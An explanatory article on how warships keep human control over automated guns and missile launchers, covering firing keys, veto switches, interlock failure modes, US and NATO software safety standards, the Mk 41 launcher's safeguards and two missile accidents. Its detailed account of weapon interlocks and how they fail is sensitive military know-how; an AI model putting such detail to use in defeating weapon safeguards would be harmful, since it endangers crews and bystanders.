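# Firing Keys and Veto Switches: Human Control of Automated Naval Weapons

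## What are firing keys and veto switches?

A firing key is a key, trigger or switch that somebody must operate before a weapon can fire. A veto switch stops a weapon that may fire if nobody intervenes. Warships carry both so that the crew can control guns and missiles that can find, select and fire on a target without further commands.

The most automatic of these weapons are close-in weapon systems (CIWS), short-range guns or missile launchers that defend a ship when an incoming missile has got past its other defences. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy's warfare centre at Dahlgren, describes them as built to respond automatically, faster than a human can react. Aegis, a US Navy combat system that works at longer range, links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. Australia also fits it to its Hobart-class destroyers. Aegis can be set to fire missiles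 at tracked objects that meet conditions the crew has chosen beforehand.

The time pressure behind automatic firing is older than computers. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, traces it to the Second World War. Before radar, a captain on the bridge was best placed to see what was happening. Radar brought in more information than anyone could piece together on the bridge, so the US Navy set up the combat information center (CIC), the room from which a crew now controls its ship's sensors and weapons. Aircraft and then guided weapons sped up the fighting until no captain could stay available and informed around the clock, and captains began to delegate decisions about weapons to their warfare officers. Automatic firing extends this delegation from officers to machines.

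### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a frigate's radar detects something small and fast coming towards the ship. The response has roughly eight steps, and a person can intervene at most of them.

1. Detect. The radar receives an echo from an object that was not there before.
2. Track. Repeated echoes give the object's position, course and speed. The running record of one object is a "track".
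3. Identify. The crew, or a computer following rules the crew has set, sorts the track into friendly, hostile or unknown. An officer who declines to call it hostile will normally keep it out of everything that follows.
4. Assign a weapon. Someone or something matches the track to a gun or a launcher. A person can refuse the match or cancel it.
5. Compute a firing solution, meaning where to aim and when to shoot so that the shell or missile meets the target. This is geometry, and the computer redoes it continually as ship and target move.
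6. Permit. A person operates the firing key.
7. Fire. Until the weapon actually goes off, a person can still take the permission back or operate a veto switch.
8. Assess. The crew or the radar checks whether the target is gone. A person can forbid the next shot, but nobody can call back a shell.

In an automatic mode, a person gives permission before the first step instead of at the sixth, by leaving the weapon set to fire on anything that meets its preset conditions. The other seven steps can then run without anyone touching a control, and the crew's only remaining role is to forbid firing. Much of the dispute over automatic naval weapons is about how early in the sequence permission may be given.

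### Keys, vetoes and interlocks

Some firing keys need only one press or turn. Others are dead-man controls, which permit firing only while a person holds them. The name comes from the idea that if the operator collapses, the hand opens and the machine stops. A dead-man control therefore requires the operator's continuous consent, whereas a key that stays closed after one turn continues to permit firing even if the person who turned it has forgotten about it.

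An interlock is a mechanical, electrical or software condition that must be met before the firing sequence can continue. In a naval gun, for example, the firing circuit "supplies firing voltage to the propelling charge primer", the small charge that sets off the main one, according to the US training text *Firing Circuits*. A companion page, *Firing Cutouts*, lists the obvious conditions that should be met before that voltage arrives: the gun points in a safe direction, the loading gear is clear of the parts that recoil, and the breechblock (the door at the back of the barrel) is fully shut.

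The interlocks in that list protect the ship and the gun crew. They don't distinguish between targets, so they will allow the gun to fire at an airliner or a missile, provided the breech is shut. Judgement about the target has to come from either a person at a key or rules written in advance.

The difference between key and veto is easiest to see as a pair of logical conditions:

- With a firing key, the weapon fires if it has a target AND every interlock is satisfied AND the key is closed.
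- With a veto switch, the weapon fires if it has a target AND every interlock is satisfied AND nobody has operated the veto.

On paper the two look almost the same, since a person can prevent the shot in either case. They differ in what happens when the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or simple lack of time. Under the first rule an idle operator means no shot, and under the second an idle operator means a shot. (A broken wire or a dead power supply raises the same question again, and the answer depends on how the designers built the circuit.)

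So a firing key typically fails when someone hesitates and a missile gets through, while a veto switch typically fails when nobody objects and the weapon destroys the wrong target.

### The order, the permission and the shot

A warship separates the order to fire, the electrical permission to fire, and the moment of firing, which people tend to treat as one event when they talk about "pulling the trigger."

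*Standard Phraseology*, an information sheet for US Navy gunnery officers, prescribes the wording of spoken gun orders, requires crews to repeat them back verbatim, and warns that a misunderstood order can severely endanger the ship. The order "Shoot" designates the station that is to control the time of firing, a narrower meaning than a civilian would guess. Three other orders restrain a gun, and they are not interchangeable.

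| Order | Firing | Tracking | Firing solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold fire" | Do not open fire, or stop | Continues, since the solution depends on it | Kept |
| "Check fire" | Stops, with stations ready to resume | Continues | Kept |
| "Cease fire" | Stops | Continues | Dropped |

The sheet prescribes "Hold fire" when the target's identity is unclear, or when nobody has yet designated it for gun or missile. "Check fire" interrupts shooting that has already begun, and "Commence fire" resumes it. After "Cease fire", the gun still has a track to follow but no current firing solution, so the crew must rebuild the solution before shooting again. Anyone aboard who notices something dangerous can order "Silence". Everybody then freezes, the senior person in the group takes charge of the problem, and work resumes on "Carry on".

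All of these orders are given to people. An order is enough to stop a gun that needs a hand on a key to fire, because the person at the key obeys it. A gun already in an automatic mode will keep firing after a shouted "check fire" until somebody moves a switch.

Electrical permission is the second event, and a crew can give or withhold it from a different station than the one used to fire. In the control system for the Navy's 5-inch gun, according to a sheet on fire control from the *Gunnery Officer* course, one station enables or disables the firing circuits of another, the weapons control console. The operator at that console may have a good track, a good solution and an order to shoot, and still be unable to fire. Firing can also require more than one permission. The training slide *Weapon Posture 1* describes a state of readiness in which the crew has installed the firing devices and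 the captain may even allow automatic tracking and engagement, but the ship cannot shoot until an operator moves the system into what the slide calls "a more tactical mode".

A gun may not fire as soon as the key is pressed. A safety sheet from the same *Gunnery Officer* course defines a hang-fire as a delay beyond the normal ignition time, and gives the example of a gun that goes off 15 seconds after the initiating action. By then the operator may well have let go of the key and the target may have moved. Withdrawing permission opens a circuit, but it cannot stop a charge that is already burning. The sheet also covers cook-off, in which a barrel hot from long firing sets off the round by heat alone. If the breech is closed, the round leaves the gun in a nearly normal manner, even though no one gave an order or used the key.

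### Guns that fired on the roll

Hang-fires and cook-offs separate the key press from the shot by accident, but navies were doing so on purpose long before digital computers. They did it because a gun on a rolling deck points too high, then too low, and a shell fired at the wrong point in the roll misses. One remedy is to correct the gun's aim continuously. Another is to set the aim for one particular tilt of the deck and fire only as the ship rolls through it.

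The Bureau of Ordnance's *Stable Element Mark 6*, a manual dated January 1944, describes a US Navy gyroscopic instrument that stood beside the gunnery computer in the ship's plotting room. A spinning gyroscope resists being tipped, so it supplied a steady horizontal against which the instrument measured the tilt of the deck. Dials on top showed the tilt in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), with 2,000 standing for a level deck. The front had three keys. One fired the guns "automatically" and another fired them by hand. The third, according to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, on Gene Slover's US Navy Fire Control Pages, sounded buzzers in the gun mounts to warn the crews just before a salvo.

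To fire on the roll, the operator turned a selector switch to "Level Fire" and cranked in the chosen angle, either level or tilted, which appeared on an outer ring dial. The inner dials turned with the ship's motion, and when they matched the outer dial, a set of contacts under the dials closed. Those contacts were in series with the automatic firing key, so current could pass only if both were closed. According to the manual, the key "should be held shut". With the key held, the gyroscope completed the circuit when the deck reached the chosen angle.

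The gyroscope fired the guns at a set angle of roll, but only while the operator's key was closed. The operator could not use that key to fire them at any other angle. An instruction to hold the key implies that it sprang open on release. If so, it was a dead-man control, and an operator who had second thoughts in the middle of a roll could let go to prevent firing.

It is hard to tell a key's job from its appearance, because the job depends on how the instrument is set. With the selector at "Continuous Fire", the gyroscope's contacts stayed closed, and the same key became an ordinary trigger that fired the guns the instant someone pressed it, so long as the rest of the circuit was complete. The hand firing key had its own path and completed the circuit regardless of what the automatic key was doing, provided the crew had closed a separate switch on the fire control switchboard. An operator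 using the hand key for selected fire watched the dials and pressed it when they matched, which replaced the automatic timing of the contacts.

Not everything that came later descends from this instrument. Firing on the roll was slow. The textbook on Gene Slover's US Navy Fire Control Pages lists its uses as shore bombardment and, in heavy weather, surface targets, and rules it out against aircraft. The gyroscope also had no part in choosing the target. People had identified the target and assigned the guns before anyone touched the key, and the machine determined only when the guns fired, within a roll of the ship. Present-day automatic weapons can also take over steps three and four of the engagement, so permission given in advance covers much more.

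### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on military automation distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A human in the loop must act before each engagement can go ahead, while a human on the loop supervises a system that will go ahead on its own unless the person stops it. The Royal Australian Navy's 2020 strategy for robotics and AI, which *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* quotes, defines the terms similarly. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person to complete its task cycle. With a human on the loop, the system performs every function itself, but a person may intervene before it has finished.

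A firing key roughly corresponds to having a human in the loop, and a veto switch to having one on the loop. The operator of the 1944 instrument was in the loop because each salvo needed a hand on a key. But if a crew turns a key once at the start of a watch, and the weapon then fires on whatever qualifies for the next four hours, nobody acts before each engagement, even though the weapon could not have fired without the key. For practical purposes that crew is on the loop, and barely even that if it cannot stop the weapon in time. Whether a crew is in the loop therefore depends partly on how many engagements a single act of permission covers.

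A single ship can work either way. According to the article, someone programs Aegis on the Hobart-class destroyers beforehand so that when a threat meets certain parameters, it either fires a missile or only recommends firing one. In the first arrangement, the system fires unless a person watching intervenes. In the second, a person must physically act at certain decision points before the missile can leave the ship. In both, people have already made decisions in the programming, hours or days before there is a target, and these decisions are easy to overlook if we count only the switches.

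The same article is mainly about "command by veto" ("command by negation" in American and allied publications), which is an arrangement between two people, although it sounds like a veto switch. The captain delegates authority to a warfare officer within defined limits. The officer then acts in the captain's presence, or over a communication circuit, and may assume the captain approves unless the captain objects. In the US Navy this officer is the tactical action officer (TAO), who fights the ship under the captain's delegated authority. When a TAO is in charge of a weapon in an automatic mode, the officer can veto the weapon's actions and the captain can veto the officer's, and at both levels not objecting counts as consent.

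Navies accept this mainly for defence, where waiting for spoken approval can mean losing the ship. According to the article, an incoming missile can get miles closer during a few extra seconds of deciding in air warfare, but offensive action seldom brings the same pressure. Practice is stricter for offensive action. The ship's commander never delegates to a warfare officer the authority to launch a strike weapon such as the Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile for hitting targets on land.

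## How do a firing key and a veto switch behave when something fails?

A firing key or veto switch may behave differently when a wire breaks or the power fails than when the operator does nothing, and its label is a poor guide to how it will fail. Of two veto switches that look identical on a console, one may block firing after a fault while the other allows it.

With both devices, the weapon fires only if the computer demands it, every permission is present and no veto is set. One demand, one permission and one veto can combine in eight ways, and only one produces a shot.

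The simplest way to build the rule is to wire electrical contacts in series in the firing line, as in the 1944 instrument for firing on the roll. Operating a firing key closes its contact. A veto switch can be wired in the same series with a normally closed contact, which stays closed until somebody presses the switch.

Another kind of veto, called an energised veto, needs power to stop the weapon. Pressing its switch sends current to a relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet), which interrupts the firing line. While everything works, an operator couldn't tell the two kinds of veto apart.

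### Four faults

Suppose the computer is demanding fire and every other interlock is satisfied. The table shows whether the weapon shoots, for each kind of control and each of four faults. The latching key is one that stays on until somebody turns it back, and in this example somebody has left it on. "Power lost" means that the control has lost its supply while the weapon still has power. (If they share a supply and it fails, nothing fires in any column.)

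| Fault | Dead-man key | Latching key, left on | Energised veto | Normally closed veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator absent | No shot | Shot | Shot | Shot |
| Wire broken | No shot, even with the key held | No shot, even with the key on | Shot, even with the veto pressed | No shot, even with the veto untouched |
| Contact welded shut | Shot, even after release | Shot, even after someone turns it back | No shot, even with the veto untouched | Shot, even with the veto pressed |
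| Power lost | No shot | No shot until power returns | Shot, even with the veto pressed | No shot until power returns |

The weak point of a dead-man key is that its contacts can weld together when an arc melts the metal. The key may then spring back as usual when the operator lets go, while the contacts stay closed.

A latching key has the same weakness, and it also stays on through a power cut. Unless the designers require somebody to turn it again, the weapon regains permission to fire when the power returns, even if the person who turned the key has left the room. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) addresses this kind of problem in weapon computers by requiring them to start up in a predetermined safe state and shut down into one, with a check that they have reached it, and to stay safe through intermittent faults and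 power fluctuations.

An energised veto is more dangerous than a normally closed one when a wire breaks. It stops the weapon by sending current down the wire, so a break disables the veto and the weapon keeps operating. The fault stays hidden until someone presses the switch. In a normally closed veto, a broken wire stops the weapon at once, which is inconvenient but alerts the crew to the fault. Designers can improve an energised veto by running a small monitoring current through its wire and sounding an alarm when the current stops, but someone must still notice the alarm and act on it.

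A welded contact can disable the energised veto too. If the contact in the operator's switch welds closed, the veto stays on permanently and the weapon can't fire, but if the relay's contact in the firing line welds closed, the operator can no longer stop the weapon from firing.

There is still a case for the energised veto, because battle damage cuts wires. If the veto is normally closed, a cut wire disarms the gun, possibly with a missile seconds away.

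### What "fail-safe" leaves open

A fail-safe control is designed to leave the weapon unable to fire after the expected failures. The dead-man key and the normally closed veto do this when a wire breaks or power is lost, but not when a contact welds shut, so whether they count as fail-safe depends on which failures the designers expected. A single contact can't protect against both a broken wire and a weld, because a broken wire has the same effect on the circuit as an open contact and a weld has the same effect as a closed one.

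Whether a weapon is safe also depends on whose safety is meant. A close-in gun that cannot fire is safe for a passing airliner and for the sailor working on the mounting, but not for the crew if a missile is on its way. NATO's guidance requires designers to identify at least one safe state for each phase of a weapon's storage, handling and use, rather than naming one safe condition for all purposes.

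### What a second contact buys

The usual remedy for a contact that may weld shut is to put a second contact in series with it, so that either one can break the circuit. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

If a contact sticks closed once in every 10,000 times it should open, and two contacts fail independently, both will stick together with probability 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or once in 100 million. Adding the second switch would then make an unwanted shot 10,000 times less likely.

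The two contacts may not fail independently. In the same damp box, they corrode together. They may also come from the same bad batch, or the same technician may have fitted both wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If 5% of failures affect both contacts at once, the chance that both stick is at least 5% of 1 in 10,000, or 5 in a million. Two separate failures happening together add only about 9 in a billion. The second contact therefore makes an unwanted shot 20 times less likely, but a third would hardly help if the shared cause makes all three stick. Making the two contacts less alike or moving them further apart would help more.

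The second contact also makes the weapon more likely to fail to fire when the crew needs it, because contacts can stay open when they should close. If each contact does so once in 1,000 times, two in series block a wanted shot with probability 1 − 0.999², or about 2 in 1,000, which is about double the chance with one contact.

Here are the same sums per million occasions. The first column of figures counts occasions when the computer signals the weapon to fire but the operator has withdrawn permission. The second counts occasions when everyone wants the weapon to fire.

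| Arrangement | Unwanted shots | Wanted shots blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One contact | 100 | 1,000 |
| Two in series, fully independent | 0.01 | about 2,000 |
| Two in series, 5% of failures shared | about 5 | about 1,950 |
| Three, of which any two must agree, 5% of failures shared | about 5 | about 53 |

Shared failures remove most of the protection but almost none of the drawback. The bottom row shows one way to avoid this tradeoff, in which three contacts vote and the weapon follows the majority. A single contact stuck open then can't keep the weapon from firing, and a single contact stuck closed can't fire it. The voting circuit can also fail, but the figures assume that it never does. When designers use redundancy, NATO requires them to identify the failures it introduces.

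Whether the second contact is worth having depends on how often the crew wants to fire and how often it doesn't, and the two situations are hard to compare. A warship's crew almost never wants to fire, which favours the extra contact, but it would prefer fewer contacts when a missile is coming.

Some military equipment has a "battle short", a control that bypasses selected safety cut-outs so that the equipment keeps running in combat. NATO accepts one where the system requires it, provided that nobody can activate it by accident or without authorisation. The designers must also analyse which unsafe conditions the crew can override at an acceptable risk. People sometimes have to override interlocks for testing, training or maintenance. The design must prevent anyone from leaving the interlocks overridden when the weapon goes back into service, and no computer may control the override.

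### When the contact is a line of code

These calculations work for contacts because a manufacturer can test thousands of them and count the failures, but they don't work for software. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) warns that estimating the failure probability of one software function is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". Redundancy also helps software less, because two copies of one program, given the same inputs, will normally make the same mistake at the same moment. The shared fraction of failures is therefore closer to 100% than to 5%.

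The standard therefore grades software by how much damage it could do and how much authority it has over the hardware. The authority scale has five categories, and the top three correspond quite closely to the difference between a key and a veto. Category 1 ("autonomous") software controls something dangerous, and nothing can reliably step in before the harm occurs. Category 2 ("semi-autonomous") software leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect the problem and intervene. Category 3 ("redundant fault tolerant") software issues a command, but a separate "control entity" must complete it, and each hazard must also have redundant, independent protection against it.

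On a plain reading, a firing key in a well-protected system puts the software in category 3. A veto puts it in category 2 if there is time to use the veto, and in category 1 if there isn't. A faster target can therefore move the same program from category 2 to category 1 by leaving too little time for the veto.

The category then helps determine how much checking the software needs. Where a mishap could kill someone, categories 1 and 2 both require engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to run in-depth safety tests. Category 3 requires all of this except the code analysis. A workable veto therefore doesn't reduce the checking required for a lethal weapon's software, while a firing key reduces it slightly. I think that is about right, given how much both devices depend on the person using them.

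A programme can skip the checks for the most critical software, but it must then record the risk as high. Its manager decides whether to pay for the checks or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

MIL-STD-882E also ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. The first choice is to design it out, followed by changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered devices (which would include interlocks), and adding warnings. Procedures and training come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone where people could die or be seriously injured. By that ranking, a standing order not to touch a key is weaker protection than a contact that stays open.

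MIL-STD-882E gives much less guidance on how to build the interlock. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on adapting a car-industry standard for military use, criticizes MIL-STD-882E for doing little to define specific remedies for each level of risk. For software analysis, MIL-STD-882E refers readers to NATO's guidance, which is far more concrete.

NATO guidance deliberately makes permission harder to give than to take back. An operator must take at least two distinct actions to start anything hazardous, and the software must check their order, but one action must be enough to stop it. In the guidance's example, the operator must be able to end a missile launch and make the missile safe with a single action. Pressing two buttons together counts as a single action. Where a person could not react in time to prevent a mishap, the software must return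 to a safe state by itself and report the failure.

Several other rules apply the lessons of wires and contacts to computers:

- If an external device needs two or more safety signals, such as one to arm a weapon and one to release it, they must not all come from the same register, a small store through which a computer passes signals. Otherwise one corrupted register could supply every permission at once, which is common-cause failure again.
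- Safety decisions must not rely on an input of all ones or all zeros. A dead or stuck line can produce exactly that pattern, so a fault could pass for a command.
- A watchdog timer must check that the computer is still working properly. The program has to keep resetting the timer, and if it stops, the system goes to a safe state. This is a dead-man control with a program in place of the hand. The program must not be able to get stuck in a small loop that happens to include the reset, which would be like a hand still gripping the key after its owner has stopped paying attention.
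- Testing must ensure that off-the-shelf software cannot create a hazard through a single failure, and that it is never the only thing controlling one.

Britain's counterpart, Defence Standard 00-56, is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NATO's guidance also uses safety cases and ranks the evidence in them. Analysis showing that dangerous faults are absent ranks highest, and proof that the developers followed good practice ranks lowest, since a careful team can still build an unsafe interlock.

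The American standard is under revision. A change issued in September 2023 added the mitigation of civilian harm to the current version. None of the edits that Hales (2023) lists in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* alters the software categories. But the plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features such as a pre-planned abort after launch, which would extend the veto beyond the moment of firing. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition would follow if the Department of Defense approved one.

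### A gun controller without embedded software

Another option is to build the controller without software. *M197 Weapon Command/Control System* (Reed, 2011), a set of slides from the US Navy's warfare centre at Crane, Indiana, describes a controller for the M197, a 20 mm gun that the Navy's MH-60S helicopter can carry. The controller's design objectives include "No microcontroller or embedded software", isolation from the rest of the aircraft except for power, safety interlocks and triggers, and as much safety as possible despite electrical interference, mechanical failure and human mistakes. A pilot or co-pilot pulls the trigger, so the controller is an example of how to build a permission. It plays no part in choosing targets.

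The control panel uses state machines instead of a program. A state machine is a circuit that can be in only a few defined states, such as "safe" and "armed", and moves between them by fixed rules. The panel's state machines run on two field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose internal connections the designers configure. If the two chips give different states for a weapon, the panel registers a fault, and the crew has to switch the system off and on again to clear it.

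A continuity loop connects the panel to the rest of the system and works like a normally closed veto. Any component that isn't ready, or that has detected a fault, can interrupt the loop. The panel then blocks arming and lights a fault lamp. A broken wire in the loop, or a loss of power to the unit that drives the gun, has the same effect.

A loop like this doesn't protect against the opposite fault, a short circuit that looks like a closed contact. To detect such shorts, the designers ran several wires to each weapon, and the electronics check them for shorts to ground, to the power supply and to each other. The control unit also checks that commands arrive in the right sequence. If they don't, it opens the loop and makes the weapon safe.

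All this checking will sometimes block a gun that the crew wants to use, the same drawback described above for the second contact. The designers therefore made some faults resettable by pressing the fault indicator, let the crew correct and clear certain faults in flight, and included a troubleshooting mode that helps to trace a bad input.

A controller without embedded software can still have design mistakes. If both chips carry the same logic, they share any error in it and will both produce the same wrong output. The Department of Defense evidently saw little difference in principle between such logic and software, since MIL-STD-882E, published the year after Reed's slides, includes complex programmable logic devices in its definition of software. Under that standard, a new controller built this way would need the same kind of safety grading as a program.

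## What stands between the computer and the missile in a vertical launcher?

The Mk 41 Vertical Launching System is a missile launcher inside the hulls of American cruisers and destroyers. The first ship to carry it entered service in 1986, and crews had fired more than 4,200 missiles from it by 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 41* (2021). It holds anti-aircraft missiles, Tomahawks and anti-submarine rockets side by side. An Aegis cruiser can prepare 32 of these weapons at once, far too many for people to handle individually, so software runs most of the launch.

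*VLS* (Schneider, 1987) describes the safeguards the Navy placed between that software and the missiles. Leo Schneider was a Navy commander and technical director of the office running the launcher programme. He knew the design well but had good reason to present it favourably.

### Loaded, connected and out of sight

Older launchers kept most of their missiles in a magazine. Before firing, machinery moved a missile onto a rail and pointed the rail at the target, so sailors could see that something dangerous was about to happen. The Mk 41 has no such step. Each missile arrives from a weapons depot in a sealed metal canister, which sailors lower into a cell that serves as both magazine and launch rail. Loading the canister connects the missile to its firing circuits. At launch, the rocket motor ignites inside the ship, two decks below the main deck, and the missile flies out through a hatch.

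The crew never sees the missile before firing it. Canisters differ in length, but a sailor can't otherwise tell at a glance what type of missile is inside or what condition it is in, and nobody can take the missile apart or test it on board. The launcher is unmanned because the Navy wanted a faster weapon that needed fewer people.

Schneider lists the designers' initial rules. Every missile would be electrically isolated until somebody intended to launch it. Every function that involved explosives would have at least three independent interlocks, some worked by people and some automatic. Any fault had to stay within one cell, or at worst within one module of eight cells. The mixture of manual and automatic interlocks matters more than the number of interlocks, because it makes a single cause less likely to defeat them all.

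A launch order starts in a weapons control system, the computers that match one kind of missile to its targets. It goes to a launch control unit, another computer outside the launcher, and then to a launch sequencer, a box on each module that combines digital electronics with relays. The main barriers along the way are these:

| Barrier | Who or what operates it | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
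| Launcher mode | Software, on command from a weapons control system | A launch order that arrives during standby or a simulation |
| Launch enable | A person with a key, in the CIC or at the launcher's local panel | A launch while the captain or TAO is withholding authority |
| Canister switch | A person, by hand, at the canister | The launch of a missile that the crew meant to keep out of use |
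| Hard-wired interrupt | A person at the local panel | A launch while somebody is inside the launcher |
| Message checks | Software | Garbled, misaddressed or out-of-order commands |
| Identity check | Software, reading a plug that depot staff fitted | The wrong type of missile or warhead |
| Hatch and readiness checks | Software, using sensors | Ignition under a closed hatch or before the missile is ready |

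### The three modes

Schneider expected the launcher to spend more than 90% of its time in standby, testing itself and waiting for commands. In simulation mode, it sends the weapons control system the replies that a real launch would produce, while the launch circuits to the sequencers stay inactive. The crew can practise with an invented missile inventory or set of faults. The launcher still tracks its true condition so that it can report it when it returns to standby.

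Only the third mode, ready alert, leads to a launch. Each weapons control system must order it separately for its own missiles, even if the launcher is already firing for another system. The launcher then ignores any other mode command until the system that ordered ready alert cancels it, so a stray command can't switch the launcher into a simulation during a launch.

The launcher changes mode within milliseconds of the command. A person may have prompted that command, but Schneider describes no switch that somebody must turn to put the launcher in ready alert. The mode is therefore a software barrier, and human permission has to come from the keys and switches.

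### Launch enable

The captain or the tactical action officer authorises launch enable, and a person turns a key on a panel in the combat information centre. The key sends a signal that closes relays in every launch sequencer. While open, these relays physically interrupt the lines that carry critical functions to the missiles. Turning the key doesn't fire anything by itself, because more relays lie further down the same path, and each closes only when its own signal arrives at the right point in the sequence.

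The crew can also use the key to stop a launch, but only until the motor ignites. Turning it back withdraws launch enable, so no missile can leave, and both the launcher and the weapons control system can begin making the missiles safe automatically. Nothing in Schneider's account suggests that anyone has to hold the key, so it is probably a latching key.

A second key, on a status panel at the launcher, is there in case battle damage cuts off the CIC and to isolate the launcher during maintenance. Integrated Publishing's *Launcher Control Units (LCUs)*, a web reprint of a Navy training manual, describes two versions of the CIC panel. One has separate sides for the forward and after launchers, and the other controls a single launcher. (Aegis ships also have a further keyed cutout, the Fire Inhibit Switch.)

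### The switch on the canister

Each canister has its own switch that mechanically breaks every ordnance line to the missile inside. Before that missile can fire, a sailor must reach the switch from a walkway in the launcher and set it to "enable" by hand. The launch sequencer only reads and reports the switch's position. With the switch at "safe", the missile should stay where it is even if every computer on the ship sends a launch command.

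The version for nuclear-armed Tomahawks also needed a key. According to Integrated Publishing's *Mk 13 Mod 0 VLS Canister*, the key was meant to prevent anyone from inadvertently selecting and launching a nuclear missile.

The weakness of this switch is that nobody can walk to a canister while a supersonic missile is approaching, and the Navy wanted a launcher with an extremely short reaction time. A crew that expects an air attack presumably has to enable its anti-aircraft missiles well beforehand. After that, the switches on those canisters no longer prevent a launch, though the switches left at "safe" still do.

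### People inside the launcher

Sailors enter the launcher to load canisters and do maintenance. While they are inside, a manually operated interrupt on the local panel prevents launches. It is hard-wired, so it doesn't depend on a program. Schneider may be describing the local launch-enable key again, since he says the key is mainly for maintenance, but he doesn't say whether the two are the same control.

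The status panel also contains a relay operated by a safety observer's switch during strikedown, the Navy's word for moving canisters in and out. Integrated Publishing's *Explosion Hazard*, which covers missile launchers in general, also calls this kind of switch the "deadman's key". It tells sailors to install the switch before entering the area around a launcher and never to leave it unattended, but despite the name, it doesn't mention holding the switch closed. The page also tells them to remove safety keys and keep them while working near powered machinery. A sailor who has the key doesn't have to rely on a colleague in another compartment to remember that somebody is inside.

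### What the software checks

The computers check every message that passes between them. They confirm that it has the right address, that it arrives in the proper order, that the command is a legal one and that it suits the type of missile and warhead. They also calculate a checksum, a number derived from the message's contents, and compare it with the one sent alongside. If a digit has changed on the way, the two will normally differ. (A 16-bit checksum, to take a common size, would pass about one randomly scrambled message in 65,536, and that message would still have to survive the other checks.)

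The receiving computer rejects the message if it finds any discrepancy. The sender may retry up to three times, after which the system treats the link as lost and switches to a backup. If the backup also fails, the launcher makes safe and powers down every missile that was communicating with that weapons control system.

These checks establish only that the order arrived as sent, and have no bearing on whether the target is the right one.

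A plug in the canister identifies the missile. Depot staff configure the plug with a 16-bit code before they seal the lid, and the launch sequencer reads it and monitors it for changes. This replaces the older check, in which a sailor looked at the missile and read its serial number. The crew now relies on work done ashore, and Schneider admits that ordnance safety practice had long favored seeing a weapon over trusting paperwork.

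Before ignition, the software confirms that the cell hatch and exhaust hatch are open and that the launcher and missile are ready. Two monitors track the cell hatch. The software also checks that the cell hatch can't close again, that missiles aren't leaving too close together and that no higher-priority launch is waiting. These conditions protect the ship from its own weapon, as a breech interlock does on a gun.

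Software can also choose the individual missile. It spreads launches across the modules to even out wear and weight. If something goes wrong, it makes the chosen missile safe and picks another. The people in the CIC may know they are about to fire an anti-aircraft missile without having chosen which one.

For certain faults, the software prompts an operator to decide whether to override and continue, which lets a person remove a barrier to launch. After a misfire, in which the missile fails to ignite on command, the software takes the whole eight-cell module out of use, but the crew can override this for the other seven cells. They can't override the loss of a cell that holds a dud, or of a module in which a missile has ignited but not left its cell.

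### A missile that lit and stayed

The Mk 41 mechanically restrains each missile, whereas a hang-fire in a gun still sends the shell out of the barrel. If a missile fails to ignite, the system makes it safe and keeps it restrained. If the motor then lights late, the missile should burn in its cell while water floods the canister. Schneider wrote that the exhaust ducts could contain a complete burn and keep working.

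The German frigate Sachsen had such a burn on 21 June 2018, during a firing exercise off Norway, when a Standard Missile-2 burned out inside its canister in the ship's Mk 41. Nobody was hurt apart from two sailors with acute stress reactions, according to Naval Today's *SM-2 missile fails to launch after booster burns out*. The Bundeswehr (2018) said that the launcher had shown no sign of a technical defect beforehand, the missile had passed a technical check, and the crew had just launched another of the same type successfully. Janes (2021) reported that the launcher was beyond repair, and that nearly three years later a plate covered the opening where it had been.

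No firing key could have prevented the accident aboard the Sachsen, because the crew wanted the missile to fire. The accident is better evidence about the automatic checks and paperwork that crews of these ships depend on to know the state of a weapon they can't inspect. In this case, nothing had indicated a problem.

### The three cardinal rules

Schneider reduces the safe operation of the launcher to three "cardinal rules":

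1. Never apply power to a missile until somebody intends to launch it.
2. Never mix simulators with live ordnance.
3. Let only trained people operate and maintain the launcher, using only authorised procedures.

The launch-enable relays and canister switches enforce much of the first rule in hardware. The other two rules depend far more on people, so they fall near the bottom of the Department of Defense's ranking of safety measures.

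The second rule exists because the Navy built simulators that behave exactly like missiles when connected to the launcher. Unlike simulation mode, which leaves the launch circuits inactive, a test with a simulator in a cell makes the launcher go through real steps and send real commands. The launcher can't distinguish the simulator from a live missile in the next cell. Since it can also select missiles automatically, a test meant for the simulator could apply power to a live missile instead.

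This leaves the crew knowing less about its own weapon. On older ships, sailors loaded a test round called a "blue missile" into the launcher every day to check that the whole system worked. The Mk 41 has no blue missile, so a weapons officer has to trust the built-in tests. Integrated Publishing's *Launcher Support Equipment* says that system-wide self-tests run only in standby with launch enable off, starting about 30 seconds after the launcher enters standby and repeating every two hours.

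Exercises with live missiles are harder still, because the ship may have to fire one practice round while keeping a full load of war missiles in neighbouring cells. The launcher has an "exercise state" for this. An operator at the launch control unit authorises particular cells, and software checks that the list exactly matches the positions of all the canister switches. If one war missile's switch is at "enable" by mistake, the launcher rejects all launch orders and won't enter ready alert. A mistake would get past this check only if the sailor on the walkway and the operator at the computer both made it.

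Taiwan's navy had a fatal accident while using a much simpler method of separating drills from real launches. On 1 July 2016, the crew of a corvette docked at Kaohsiung was rehearsing for an exercise with Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missiles. The defence ministry found that the crew had connected four missiles to the firing system but had only two simulation devices to keep missiles from launching, according to Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016). A petty officer, alone in the operations room, then gave the command to fire two missiles. A simulation device stopped one, but the other hit a fishing boat 40 nautical miles away and killed its captain.

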